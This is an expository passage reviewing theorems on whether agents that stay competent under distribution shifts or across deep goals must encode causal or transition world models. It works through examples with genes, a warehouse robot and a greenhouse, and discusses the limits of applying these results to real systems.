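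An agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether $Z$ is active in a cell. It sees no measurements, but the laboratory announces what it has done. Suppose the laboratory switches $Y$ off in a share $q$ of the cells and switches $Z$ on in the rest. When $q$ is small, the agent should guess "active". If $Y \to Z$ is true, $Z$ is inactive in $0.7q$ of the cells, so the best guess changes to "inactive" when $0.7q = 0.5$, at $q = 0.71$. An observer who sees the guess change there can work backwards:

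$$P(Z=0 \mid do(Y=0)) = \frac{0.5}{0.71} \approx 0.7.$$

A second series of mixtures, with $Y$ switched on in a share $q$ of the cells and $Z$ switched off in the rest, reveals $P(Z=1 \mid do(Y=1))$ in the same way.

| True graph | Y off in a share q, Z on in the rest | Y on in a share q, Z off in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Y → Z | guess changes at q = 0.71 | guess changes at q = 0.56 |
| Z → Y | guess never changes | guess changes at q = 0.83 |

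A competent agent's guesses therefore distinguish two models that no amount of passive data could separate. In larger graphs, the observer starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works upstream. The observer must know the utility function and the list of variables, but needs no measurements of the environment.

The original theorem excludes agents that change their surroundings, as most agents do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to such agents. However, the algorithm in their earlier workshop paper requires as input which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities, which is the information a planner most needs. In their example of an AI-controlled sprinkler, the observer must already know how the sprinkler and the rain affect the grass to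 learn from the agent's choices how the chance of rain depends on the month.

### Agents that reach distant goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and it can reach every state from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ for goals up to depth $n$ if its chance of achieving each of them is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

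Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again uses the point where a choice changes. Suppose the warehouse robot gets up the ramp on 80% of attempts and otherwise rolls back to the bottom. We ask it to make 50 attempts and to signal with its first action whether it is aiming for at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A competent robot signals "more" when $k$ is small and "at most" when $k$ is large, switching near $k = 40$. We divide 40 by 50 to estimate the probability of success as 0.8.

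For a transition with probability 0.5, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Failure rate | Depth 51 | Depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.032 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it maintains its success rate on very deep goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.006 even for a perfect agent. That is six times the probability itself, so the agent's model may be badly wrong about the transition.

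Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. Even so, the recovered model's average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the depth at which an agent still did well on average.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If every goal must be achieved by the next step, an optimal agent only has to choose the action most likely to succeed. A robot that prefers the ramp to the corridor might be in a warehouse where the ramp works 90% of the time and the corridor 80%, or one where the rates are 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent puts no useful bound on any transition probability. Deeper goals reveal more because they make the agent compare an action's success rate with a number.

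The recovered probabilities are interventional because they describe the results of the agent's own actions. An agent that believed the hospital's misleading recovery rates would withhold the drug and fail too often to meet a strict bound. But the recovered probabilities may not determine how variables within a state affect one another. Suppose each state records the temperature and humidity of a greenhouse. The transition probabilities give the joint distribution of the next temperature and humidity after each action, and this distribution is usually compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between them. An agent can plan perfectly with its existing actions without knowing the direction, but it would need to know the direction if someone installed a dehumidifier. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing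 new goals in the same environment.

### What one reward reveals

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much the optimal policy for a single reward function reveals about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. It assumes that the observer initially considers all transition probabilities equally likely, that the reward depends only on the state and is not constant, and that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Under these assumptions, learning the policy provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

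There are $m^n$ such policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely environment where another policy is optimal, so each policy is optimal in the same share of environments. Because ties have probability zero, that share is $1/m^n$, and learning which policy is optimal reduces the space of possible environments by a factor of $m^n$.

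Specifying which of 4 actions to take in each of 10 states requires 20 bits, while fully describing the environment's transition probabilities requires 360 real numbers. Success at one task is therefore evidence of only a very partial model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that agents that carry out intentions expressed in language must have predictive models, but only of the states and actions relevant to those intentions.

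### Hidden states and average performance

The 2025 theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires a failure rate below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chooses between two alternatives by coin toss achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. The error then shrinks as $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem.

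The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves. There is no time limit, so only the agent's first action requires knowledge. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, and may reach the goal without realizing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities.

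*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals of this second kind. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and an event that the agent might then observe, and the agent bets for or against the event. Nayebi assumes only low average regret, measured as a share of the best possible success rate. If an event has probability 0.75, an agent that bets the wrong way with probability $w$ has regret $\tfrac{2}{3}w$, so an agent with 2% regret bets the wrong way only 3% of the time.

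The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, and a door ahead is open 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. A robot that does not remember which way it turned must bet the same way in both, and its average regret is one third. An agent with low regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

Even perfect bets do not reveal an event's probability, since an agent should bet on the event whether that probability is 60% or 90%. Nayebi proves that the probability can be estimated by asking the agent to choose between the event and lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. The method recovers what the agent would observe after various actions, but different hidden mechanisms may explain those observations equally well. It does not recover counterfactuals,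 which even perfect knowledge of interventions generally does not determine.

### From the theorems to real systems

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, including those it cannot observe. Nobody can run all these tests, so applying the theorem to a real system requires extrapolation. Their simulations recovered approximate models from agents in 1,000 random environments, each with only two hidden binary variables. They expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply less complete causal knowledge. This is plausible, but which shifts are tested matters more than how many. For example, an agent tested only on cells where the laboratory sets $Z$ directly could score perfectly without knowing anything about $Y$.

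The agent also receives a description of each shift from outside the causal graph. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that real agents must detect changes through their own senses. Richens and Everitt answer that knowing the shift only makes the task easier, so any knowledge the agent needs for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. This is correct, but an agent that cannot detect a shift will usually have high regret, and the theorem does not apply to agents with high regret.

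A more serious question is whether the agent uses the recovered model. The post argues that "world model" is a misleading term here, because the theorem concerns the agent's behaviour and leaves open what happens inside it. An agent could simply look up its answers in a table that listed the best guess for each of a million values of $q$, and an observer could still use the table to calculate the gene probabilities very accurately. Such tables become impossibly large in complex environments, so a capable agent probably computes its choices from something more compact. That argument rests on practical limits on memory, not on the theorems. Richens and colleagues likewise state that their result does not show that an agent plans with its model.

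Evidence that a system uses an internal model has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which represented the state of the board internally. When researchers edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the network used the representation, though representing the current board does not amount to modelling how actions change it. An agent may also know more than its behaviour shows, since it can have an accurate model and still plan badly.

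None of these theorems implies that an agent has causal knowledge if it is competent only on its training distribution. Suppose an agent has unlimited passive records of genes $Y$ and $Z$. In unaltered cells it should always guess that $Z$ is active, which is right 60% of the time whichever graph is true. The laboratory then switches $Y$ off in every cell. If $Y \to Z$ is true, "inactive" is now right 70% of the time. If $Z \to Y$ is true, "active" is still right 60% of the time. The records are the same in both cases, so a method that relies on them alone must guess "inactive" with the same probability $p$ in both. Its regret is $0.4(1-p)$ in the first case and $0.2p$ in the second, so its regret is at least 0.13 in one of the two cases.

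Richens and Everitt conclude that any method that guarantees low regret under all these shifts must have training data or assumptions that identify the causal model. A little data from altered environments, such as measurements of $Y$ from cells where the laboratory had switched $Z$ on, can be enough. An agent without such data may still adapt well if its built-in assumptions happen to favour the true graph, but no one can tell from its score on unaltered cells whether they do.
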